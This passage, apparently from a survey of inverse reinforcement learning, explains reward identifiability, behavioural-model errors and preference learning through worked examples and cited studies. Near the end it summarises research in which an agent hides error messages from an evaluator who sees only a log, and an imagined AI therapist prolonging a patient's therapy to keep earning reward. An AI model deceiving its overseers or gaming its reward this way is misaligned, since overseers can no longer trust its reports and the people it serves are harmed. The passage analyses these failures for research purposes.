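Under either reward, the demonstrator presses green 84% of the time in the kitchen and red 67% of the time in the hall. But with a discount factor of 0.5, the demonstrator presses red in the hall 59% of the time under the true reward and 77% under the false one.

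These two discount factors also rule out every other false reward except those that differ from the true one by a constant. At γ = 0.9, each undetectable change comes from a pair of numbers, x for the kitchen and y for the hall. It adds 0.1x to green in the kitchen, 0.1y to green in the hall and x − 0.9y to red in the kitchen. If the change is also undetectable at γ = 0.5, it must come from another pair, x̃ and ỹ. Equating the amounts added to green gives 0.1x = 0.5x̃ and 0.1y = 0.5ỹ, so x̃ = 0.2x and ỹ = 0.2y. Doing the same for red in the kitchen gives x − 0.9y = x̃ − 0.5ỹ = 0.2x − 0.1y, so x = y. The change therefore adds the same number to all four rewards.

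The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. The undetectable changes in each environment form a subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through zero. A change is undetectable across several environments only if it lies in all their subspaces. Constants lie in every subspace, and adding an environment either shrinks the set of changes common to all of them or leaves it the same.

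The learner can use two discount factors only if it knows both, and a person's discount factor is usually as hidden as the reward. Changing the dynamics is easier. Cao and colleagues also found that one environment can be enough under certain assumptions about the reward. In one case, the demonstrator's behaviour changes as a known deadline approaches while the reward stays fixed. In another, the reward depends only on the state, and the available actions lead to sufficiently different places.

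### A test that needs no demonstrations

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check it by computing the rank of a matrix, which is the number of linearly independent columns. The matrix contains the coefficients of the equations in step 3 and has nk rows and 2n columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, one less than the maximum because the constant always remains free. With three demonstrators, the matrix is larger and the required rank is 3n − 1.

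The matrix contains only the dynamics and discount factors, so a researcher can run the test before collecting any demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues tried it on 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. On a 10 × 10 grid, lowering the share of random movement from 40% to 20% gave a second environment that was different enough.

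Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are used. A person who loves rain and one who hates it can behave identically, because neither can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state evolves independently of the agent and the rest of the state. Many economic models include such a part, for example customer demand or market fluctuations.

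This kind of ambiguity is often harmless, since the weather will be beyond the agent's control in the next environment too. Rolland and colleagues gave a second, weaker test for whether a reward inferred in two environments is safe to use in a third. The reward is safe if a demonstrator in the third environment would not narrow the choice any further. If the test fails, some reward that fits both demonstrators leads to suboptimal behaviour in the third environment. They tried the test on a grid where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. Demonstrators under four different wind patterns did not identify the reward, yet an agent trained on the inferred reward behaved optimally under a new pattern.

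Knowing the features of the reward can remove the ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the rank was 552, short of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and new investment. With this assumption, two environments were enough to recover the weights exactly, with no constant left undetermined. The true reward in that model was such a sum, but a researcher studying a real firm could not assume this.

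### Why passing the test is not enough

The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer when the dynamics are known exactly. Estimated dynamics contain small random errors, which can raise the rank of a matrix that should fail the test. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the matrix's second-smallest singular value to exceed a threshold. This value measures how strongly the equations respond to the hardest change to detect, other than a constant shift. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the threshold is ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. For four actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε.

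Even when the dynamics are known perfectly, the learner has to estimate the policies from a finite number of observed choices. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in those estimates can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the equations are poorly conditioned, meaning that some changes in the reward barely affect behaviour.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between two environments by the principal angles between their subspaces of undetectable reward changes. It takes this measure from a 2024 paper by Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour. In the two-room example, each setting has a single direction of undetectable change apart from constants, so there is only one angle. At 0°, the same changes are undetectable in both settings, so the second adds no information.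 The wider the angle, the easier it is to detect in one setting a change that is undetectable in the other.

The next table compares three possible second settings for the two rooms. In the last one, the discount factor stays at 0.9 but the buttons swap functions, so green moves the agent and red keeps it in place. The final column gives roughly how many visits to the hall are needed for the gap between the two predictions to reach two standard errors.

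| Second setting | Angle | Red in the hall, true reward | Red in the hall, false reward | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.89 | 0.3° | 66.3% | 66.8% | 30,000 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 15° | 59% | 77% | 30 |
| Buttons swapped | 84° | 39% | 94% | 3 |

All three settings pass the rank test, but the first is close to useless in practice.

### How quickly the error shrinks

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses how many demonstrations a learner needs in one environment when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its main tool is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the optimal return curves as the weights change. A small change in the weights visibly alters behaviour where the curvature is strong but has no effect on it where the curvature is zero.

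They proved that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour if and only if their difference lies in a zero-curvature direction. These directions are the same whatever the true weights are, so a researcher who doesn't know the reward can still find out which parts of it are identifiable.

The squared error in the identifiable part of the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. When the dynamics are deterministic and the behavioural model is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The error measure counts mistakes in the weights only to the extent that they affect behaviour in the demonstration environment. A small error therefore suggests that imitation will work well there, but it doesn't guarantee that the inferred weights will work in an environment where behaviour depends on other parts of the reward.

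### Choosing where to demonstrate next

Villin and colleagues extended this analysis to a learner that can choose among a fixed set of environments. Such a choice is realistic when the environment is cheap to change and the demonstrator's time is expensive. A robotics laboratory can easily vary the weight or friction of an object, for example, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their method works as follows:

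1. Collect demonstrations in each environment in turn until the estimate of the reward is roughly right.
2. For every environment, use that estimate to calculate which parts of the reward would affect behaviour there.
3. Ask for the next demonstration in the environment that depends most on parts of the reward the data have not yet settled.
4. Update the estimate and return to step 2.

Step 3 collects the next demonstration in the environment where the bound on the agent's regret is currently largest. Villin and colleagues proved that, after the first phase, the largest regret across the available environments falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on the number of identifiable reward directions, not the number of environments. Their bound for a learner that cycles through the environments grows with the number of environments, because many of the demonstrations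 may be redundant.

In an environment outside the set, the regret has a second part that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the available ones. Only adding a suitable environment to the set would reduce it. This second part measures the size of a gap that Rolland and colleagues' test for a third environment only reports as present or absent.

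Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 mazes with randomly placed walls, where the agent earns rewards for reaching and waiting at any of three goals. Active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same worst-case regret that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. This result came from a version that skips step 1, which the proof requires. The full method caught up with that version only after about 60 demonstrations. The theoretical length of the first phase depends on the unknown reward, so the researchers set it to a third of the total budget, which they consider too cautious.

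The active method often chose mazes in which no goal was reachable. A demonstration in such a maze can be among the most informative available, even though the demonstrator fails the task. If the maze is open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares have the same reward.

In a second experiment, the learner had ten randomly generated environments with 20 states each. In one version the ten environments differed from one another by similar amounts, and in the other by very unequal amounts. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured the learner's worst regret across 1,000 environments it had never seen.

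| Method | Regret × 100, similar differences | Regret × 100, unequal differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without step 1 | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, full method | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments differed by similar amounts, using a variety of them mattered far more than selecting them cleverly. In the last two rows, a reward inferred from a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the demonstrator's actions, which is evidence against the idea that a reward transfers better than a policy.

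### Transfer to one known environment

A learner often has demonstrations from one environment but must act in another, as when a car learns from a driver on a test track and then drives on city streets. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case without trying to resolve the ambiguity. They choose one reward by a convention that fixes its average in each state, for example by giving one action a known reward. In Cao and colleagues' formula, this settles the free number for each state. A different convention could lead to different behaviour in the new environment.

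Once the convention is fixed, the obvious method is to estimate the reward from the demonstrations and then compute a policy for the new environment. Any fitting error in the first step carries over into the reward used in the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, so that small fitting errors cancel to a first approximation, although errors in the estimated dynamics remain.

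The experiment used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations, with "no treatment" as the action whose reward was known. With 2,500 demonstrated episodes, the joint method cut the squared error in the estimated value of the patient states from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

A variant that started from the two-stage solution and learned a correction also had a regret of 0.168, even though its reward was much less accurate, with a squared error of 18.6 against the two-stage method's 5.6. The more accurate reward did not give a better policy, even in the new environment.

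### What the proofs assume

All these results require the reward to stay the same from one environment to the next. This is a demanding requirement because Cao, Rolland, Villin and their colleagues define the reward for a state and an action. If the demonstrator in the two-room example likes staying in the kitchen, rather than pressing green itself, then swapping the buttons changes the reward for green in the kitchen from 1 to 0. The equations in step 3 would wrongly treat these two rewards as the same. This is the same mistake as in the swapped corridor, where an action was confused with its result.

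The equations can sometimes reveal a false assumption. A 100-square grid with four actions gives 400 equations, but only 199 are needed to find the reward, which leaves 201 as checks. If no reward satisfies them all, at least one assumption is false. With estimated policies, though, the equations never hold exactly, and a mismatch does not show which assumption failed.

Most of the work on finite data also requires knowledge of the features. Villin and colleagues avoid guessing at features in their experiments by giving the learner the complete list of states and actions, which is possible because their largest environment has 49 states. They leave rewards learned by neural networks to future work.

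The proofs also require a known model of how the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward. Amin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, while the other proofs rely mainly on the maximum causal entropy model with a known β. Rolland and colleagues extended their results to a broader family of noisy demonstrators, but the extension still requires knowing which member of the family produced the demonstrations.

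## What happens when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The proofs about several environments assume that the model of the demonstrator's behaviour is correct. With real people, the learner has to guess how actions follow from the reward, or infer this along with the reward. Adding environments does not solve the problem, because people carry their biases from one to the next.

### The same actions from opposite rewards

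In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a demonstrator as a reward function R and a planner p, which can be any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A rational planner returns the best policy for the reward, while a human planner would include every bias that makes people's actions differ from what they want. The learner observes only the policy, p(R), so every pair of planner and reward that produces this policy fits the data perfectly.

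In the A–B–G corridor, the demonstrator always goes right. This behavior fits two explanations equally well: a rational planner with a reward of 1 for reaching G, or an anti-rational planner, which chooses the worst policy for its reward, with a reward of −1 for reaching G. Going straight to G from A returns −0.9, and any delay would make the loss smaller, so the anti-rational planner goes straight there. An assistant that accepted the second explanation would try to help by keeping the demonstrator away from G.

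Every planner has such a counterpart. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The two pairs behave identically in every environment, so no collection of environments can separate them.

For every reward function, not just the opposite one, some planner turns it into the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017: if the true reward could be anything, then for every policy, some possible reward gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. Watching the demonstrator does not lower this bound, because it rules out no reward.

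### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit equally well, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both, known as their Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits the data contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward produces it. A few extra instructions therefore turn a program for the pair into a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
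2. A few more instructions turn the policy into one of the trivial pairs in the table below.
3. The trivial pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits.

| Planner | Reward | What the demonstrator would want |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the demonstrator does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what it does, mistakes included |
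| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the demonstrator does, 0 for anything else | To do anything else |

Simplicity also does little to separate a sensible pair from its negative, which needs only two more minus signs. The proof limits the difference in length between the two, but the difference need not be zero. If the minus signs add five bits, a learner that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would favour the original by 32 to 1. But which of the two is shorter can depend on the programming language, and the trivial pairs may be shorter than both.

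The choice of language matters because someone could design one in which the correct pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as negating a reward, have short programs.

They argue, but do not prove, that the correct pair is much longer than the trivial ones, because a faithful planner would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Behaviour alone does not determine which of these choices count as mistakes, since people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and one person can change their mind. Even if the correct pair turned out to be the shortest of all, the trivial pairs would be only slightly longer.

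### Assumptions that data cannot supply

The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone.

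Standard methods already contain such an assumption. In the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, reversing the sign of β and of every return leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A judge who picks the dry route 98.9% of the time could have β = 1 and like staying dry, or could have β = −1, dislike staying dry, and usually pick the option they like less. Researchers exclude the second possibility by requiring β to be positive. This is reasonable, but no comparison could confirm it.

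Stronger assumptions about the demonstrator exclude more rewards but are more likely to be false. Economists who infer preferences by assuming that people choose rationally would have to conclude that a person who misses an achievable goal wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given some minimal set of assumptions, the rest can be inferred from data. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model from data, but Skalse and Abate report that the attempt met significant practical difficulties.

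### Which mistakes are harmless

A behavioural model does not have to be exactly right to be useful, and Skalse and Abate worked out which errors the common models tolerate. Let g be the rule by which the demonstrator's policy really follows from the reward, and let f be the rule the learner assumes. If the true reward is R\*, the learner observes the policy g(R\*) and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward R_H for which

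f(R_H) = g(R\*)

They call f robust to g if every such R_H is equivalent to R\*, whatever R\* is. Their definition also requires that f differ from g, explain every policy g produces, and lead to an equivalent reward if f were correct. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
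|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the demonstrator tries every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward.

In the corridor, a demonstrator who picks a random action one time in ten goes right 95% of the time at both A and B. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 concludes that going right is better than going left by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in both states. The true differences are 0.09 at A and 0.19 at B. The inferred reward still leads an agent to G, but under that reward a wrong turn is equally bad in both states, when it is really about twice as bad at B. The inferred reward can therefore misrank policies that make mistakes.

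Under the perfect-optimality model, the learner assumes that the demonstrator uses every optimal action and no others. Each set of optimal actions then corresponds to exactly one pattern of behaviour, so any departure from that pattern leads the learner to infer the wrong set.

### Errors about time and consequences

None of the three models is robust to errors in the discount factor or the dynamics. For example, the demonstrator may be more impatient than the learner assumes, or may misjudge where actions lead.

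Suppose a noisy demonstrator with γ = 0.98 repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 100 after 200 steps. The demonstrator values the delayed reward at 0.98²⁰⁰ × 100 ≈ 1.76. The learner is given the value of the immediate reward and computes the 1.76 from the choice frequencies, but it assumes γ = 0.99. It therefore infers a delayed reward of 1.76 / 0.99²⁰⁰, which is about 13 instead of 100. With a delay of only 10 steps, the same error in γ would have given about 90. Even a small error in γ causes a large error in the inferred reward if the delay is long enough.

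Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores harmless differences, such as potential shaping. If the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the true one, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to lie within any distance below 0.5 of the true reward, and rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. The same holds if the assumed dynamics are slightly wrong. The proof uses changes to the reward that affect behaviour at one discount factor but not at another, as in the two-room example.

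Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed policy, such as those from estimating it with limited data. If pressing a button has a reward of 0.004 and the alternative has a reward of 0, a demonstrator with β = 1 presses it 50.1% of the time. If the reward for pressing is −0.004, the demonstrator presses it 49.9% of the time. An error of 0.2 percentage points in the measured frequency therefore reverses the inferred preference. They acknowledge that their proof relies on almost indifferent demonstrators like this one, and that these are unlikely in practice. Their results about the discount factor and dynamics are also worst cases, in which the true reward may be any function of states, actions and outcomes.

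### A bound on the typical error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether the inferred reward at least improves as the model of the demonstrator improves. They describe the reward by a list of parameters, θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the assumed and real action probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

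Their worst-case theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and to any set of recorded actions. It shows that a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still cause the learner's squared error in θ to exceed half its largest possible value. The construction makes the recorded actions much more probable for some values of θ, but only in intervals so narrow that the policy as a whole hardly changes. The learner is misled because it infers θ from those actions alone. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's bias has to match the data set exactly.

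They obtained a better result by assuming that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that, for every state and action, the graph of the action's log-probability against θ bends downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least some number c. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has begun to make an action less popular, raising it further never makes the action more popular again. On this assumption,

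average of ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The first average is over possible data sets and the second is over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem that violates this natural-sounding condition. Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque and object that the study does not settle whether it usually holds. They also criticise the study for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, and for comparing rewards by numerical distance, since two numerically close rewards can lead to very different behaviour.

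The theorem is compatible with the negative results about discounting, because its limit can be extremely loose. For a demonstrator whose discount factor γ_true differs from the assumed one, Hong and colleagues proved that

average KL divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ_assumed − γ_true| / [(1 − γ_assumed)(1 − γ_true)]

With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the right-hand side is 400, which rules out almost nothing. The bound is proportional to the error in γ, but the same error gives a much larger bound when the demonstrator cares about the distant future.

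### Tests with simulated and human biases

Hong and colleagues' experiments gave more encouraging results than the worst cases. In three small grids, an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1 or continue past lava to a goal whose larger reward the learner had to infer. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk, and others were too impatient. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the real behaviour diverged from the assumed behaviour.

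The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning the game.

For the human test, the researchers collected landings from 10 people and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then varied the learner's behavioural model in steps from a near-optimal player to the imitation policy, and the error in the inferred position fell as the model became more like the human players. The error had to be small at the last step, where the model and the demonstrator were the same policy, so the useful finding is that partial improvements to the model also reduced it.

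These tests avoid the main difficulties in the theory. Each has only one unknown number, so the learner cannot confuse one part of the reward with another, and the data are chosen to identify that number. The tests support the view that a better behavioural model helps when researchers already know the form of the reward. They are weaker evidence about rewards with many unknown parts, where a wrong model can cause more kinds of error.

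Hong and colleagues also measured the error in the reward parameters, not the regret of an agent trained on them. They explain that, if the new environment could be anything, its dynamics might magnify even a small error in the reward.

### Learning the advantage instead of the reward

A wrong behavioural model can also produce a reward that is wrong almost everywhere but leads to the right behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studied this in preference learning, where a person compares two short segments of behaviour.

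Most methods assume that a person compares two segments by adding up the reward in each. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, and one segment moves two steps towards the goal while the other moves two steps away. Both total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent, but most people would prefer the segment that approaches the goal. Knox and colleagues instead assume that people judge by regret, which is 0 for the segment that approaches the goal and 4 for the other, because its two steps are wasted and the agent needs two more to retrace them.

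The regret of a single action is the advantage with its sign reversed. The optimal advantage is

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

where Q\* is the expected return from the Boltzmann formula and V\*(s) is its value for the best action in state s. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one.

A method that assumes people judge segments by summed reward fits a number to each step so that the differences between segment totals explain the judgements. If people actually judge by regret, the numbers that explain their judgements are the advantages, A\*. The method therefore learns A\* but treats it as the reward.

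With perfect data, this mistake does not change which policies are optimal. An agent that always takes the best action earns 0 at every step, and no policy can earn more because no advantage is positive. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*, averaged over the states each action can lead to. In the corridor, this potential left only penalties for wrong moves.

Knox and colleagues suggest that this explains why methods based on summed reward work well even though summed reward describes human judgements poorly. They apply the same explanation to language models. Training often treats each reply in a conversation as a separate task, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0. This is hard to justify if the learned numbers are rewards, but it makes no difference if they are advantages, because an agent can then choose the best reply without looking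 ahead.

### When the advantage stops working

Training on learned advantages can fail because a constant added to every step cannot be detected by comparing segments of equal length. In a task that ends at a goal, such a constant can make never finishing more rewarding than reaching the goal, as it did in the corridor when every move earned an extra 1.

Knox and colleagues found that the total reward around a loop, a path that returns to its starting state, predicts this failure. If any loop has a positive total, the agent can earn unlimited reward by repeating it and never ends the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent ends the task even when the best policy would be to continue.

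They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids. In each run, they compared an agent trained with the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the action with the highest number in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop rule correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. Simulated judges who followed the regret model made the judgements, so the experiment tests the consequences of that model, not whether people follow it.

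Training can include segments that continue past the end of the task, where every further step has a reward of 0. These segments give the learner a fixed reference point and bring the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, but Knox and colleagues warn that a bias towards or against ending the task often remains. They recommend directly choosing the action with the highest learned advantage, which avoids the problem because adding the same constant to every advantage does not change which action has the highest one.

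Neither approach helps if the dynamics change. In the swapped corridor, going right at A keeps the agent there but still has a learned value of 0, so an agent that uses the old advantages stays at A forever.

### When a means becomes an end

The result is much worse if the learner stores a state's value as that state's reward without subtracting the previous state's value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. In the second case, an assistant that attributes her choice to taste will serve more vegetables, when it could have looked for healthier ice cream.

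They analyse the mistake in an environment with three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and then reaches the means.
- At the means, the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the end.
- At the end, the reward is a large number M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The aim is to maximize average reward per step. With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average (15 in the common state and one in each of the others) and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. Staying at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

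Suppose the inferred reward is correct except at the means, where it is x instead of −1. Staying there earns x per step, while repeating the cycle earns an average of (20 + x)/17 per step. If x is greater than 1.25, staying earns more, so an agent trained on this reward goes to the means and stays there forever, even when the inferred reward for the end is almost 16 times as large.

Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of reward and value:

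inferred reward = (1 − b) × true reward + b × value

The number b measures how much the learner confuses the two, and the value of a state is how much better than average the future looks from there. In this example, a b of about 0.13 is enough to trap the agent at the means, and with M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, about 0.002 is enough. They proved that, for any fixed amount of confusion, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to the worst possible average reward.

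Ordinary preference learning can cause complete confusion (b = 1). Suppose people compare single moves from the same state and take into account how promising the resulting state is, but the method assumes they consider only the reward. If the comparisons link all the states, the inferred reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, an agent trained on this inferred reward stays at the means whenever M is above about 1.08.

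The advantage differs from the value function because it subtracts the value of the current state. With M = 20, the advantage of staying at the means is −1 − 1.12 = −2.12, because the agent gains no value by remaining where it is. The value function instead rewards the agent again at every step for being in a promising position. When outcomes are certain and both segments start in the same state, a judge who uses regret and one who adds the value of the final state give identical answers, because the starting value cancels. Whether the learner infers harmless or harmful rewards can then depend on whether it assigns them to actions or to states.

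The danger arises when high-reward states are hard to revisit and promising low-reward states are easy to revisit or remain in. Marklund and colleagues point to an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the trained agent stayed at the top instead of going on to the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute, because each short success earns reward and a cured patient would no longer need therapy.

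The Montezuma's Revenge case resembles the theory but does not test it precisely, because nobody has shown that the learned reward was an exact mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect a definition that requires an exact mixture to be too strict for real environments, and they have not extended their theorem beyond the three-state example.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

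Even a person who judges behaviour by its summed reward can mislead the learner if part of that behaviour is hidden from them. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that installs software while an evaluator sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so when the log contains no errors, the evaluator has to guess whether the installation failed and the agent hid the error, or the agent never attempted it. An evaluator who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the log without errors to one that shows an error.

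A method that assumes the evaluator saw everything then rewards the agent for hiding failures. In another example, the evaluator doubts that a silent installation took place, so the agent prints a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that these are the two basic ways to fail when each state always produces the same observation. A policy that the method wrongly rates as best differs in one of two ways from a truly best policy that the method rates lower. It either leads the evaluator to overestimate its performance more, or gives up true reward so that the evaluator underestimates that performance less.

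Correcting the behavioural model does not always solve the problem. Suppose the learner knows exactly what the evaluator believes after each possible log. Let G be the list of true returns, with one entry for everything that could have happened. Let B be a table with one row for each log, giving the probability that the evaluator assigns to each possibility. The evaluator's judgements depend only on the averages BG. If a change G′ to the returns satisfies

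BG′ = 0

then B(G + G′) = BG, and the evaluator would give exactly the same answers. Lang and colleagues proved that the returns remain ambiguous by exactly these changes, apart from a constant, as long as some reward function can produce them.

A successful installation, for example, leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, and the true returns are 6 without suppression and 2 with it. We can infer only the average, 4, from the evaluator's judgements. Returns of 0 without suppression and 8 with it have the same average, but an agent trained on them would always suppress error messages. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

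In the example with the long log, the ambiguity disappears because no reward function can produce the changes that the evaluator would miss. Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators, using two settings for each. The method that assumed full visibility failed in all four cases. A method that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three cases and failed in the fourth because of ambiguity. Ambiguity was also present in one of the three successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

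Lang and colleagues proved that where there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred returns. The constant of proportionality can be large if the evaluator's judgements barely respond to some changes in the returns. Applying the result also requires a reasonably accurate account of what a real evaluator believes, and they point out that people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. They suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features that matter to the reward, but the learner would then need to know those features in advance.

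## Simulations that compare the inferred reward with the true one

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true reward and generates demonstrations from it. The experimenter can then check whether an agent trained on the inferred reward completes the task and how far the inferred reward is from the true one. With a human demonstrator, the experimenter can check only the agent's performance.

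### Ng and Russell's three experiments

Ng and Russell tested the methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* on three small tasks. The simplest is a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent starts in the lower-left corner and heads for the upper-right one. Each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The program receives the dynamics and the demonstrator's action in every square. The Gradient reproduces the true reward, which is nonzero in only one square.

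*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, by a programmer publishing as Shaz-5, repeats all three tests and describes the inferred reward on the grid as close to the true one. The program accepts only rewards that make the demonstrator's policy optimal, so good behaviour is built into this test. The inferred reward is close to the true one partly because the program favours rewards with many zeros, and the true reward is zero in 24 of the 25 squares.

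In the mountain-car task, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill, and the true reward is −1 for every step until it does. The car's position and velocity vary continuously, so the reward can't be listed in a table, and Ng and Russell used a weighted sum of 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position instead. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) explains that the program checks the optimality condition at a sample of states and penalises violations without forbidding them, because there may be no combination of the features that satisfies every condition.

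Shaz-5 reports that the inferred reward has the structure of the true one. Matching the structure may not be enough in a task that ends at a goal. A reward of 0 on the slope and 1 at the top has the same shape as the true reward, but because the true task has no discounting, the car would earn the same total reward however long it took to reach the top.

The last task is a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus noise. The true reward is 1 in a small square in one corner and 0 elsewhere. The learner has only sampled trajectories to work from, and it searches for weights much as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm later did. Shaz-5 calls the results "reasonable", while Parr considers the original algorithm impractical but an important first step.

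Zhu and colleagues rewrote Ng and Russell's program so that standard optimisation software can solve it directly. They also measured how closely both the rewards and the actions matched, which is more informative about the size of the gap than words like "close" and "reasonable".

### What a network learned in place of the goal

A learned reward function can be wrong even when it is trained on true rewards. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) recorded an expert's moves in simulated environments, labelled each move with its true reward and trained a neural network to predict the labels. This should be easier than IRL, where the learner never sees a reward.

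One environment, CoinFlipGoal, is a grid drawn as an 11 × 11 greyscale image. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears at random in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. The network receives one image from before the move and one from after it. The environment's code finds the goal in the "before" image and checks whether the agent covers it in the "after" image.

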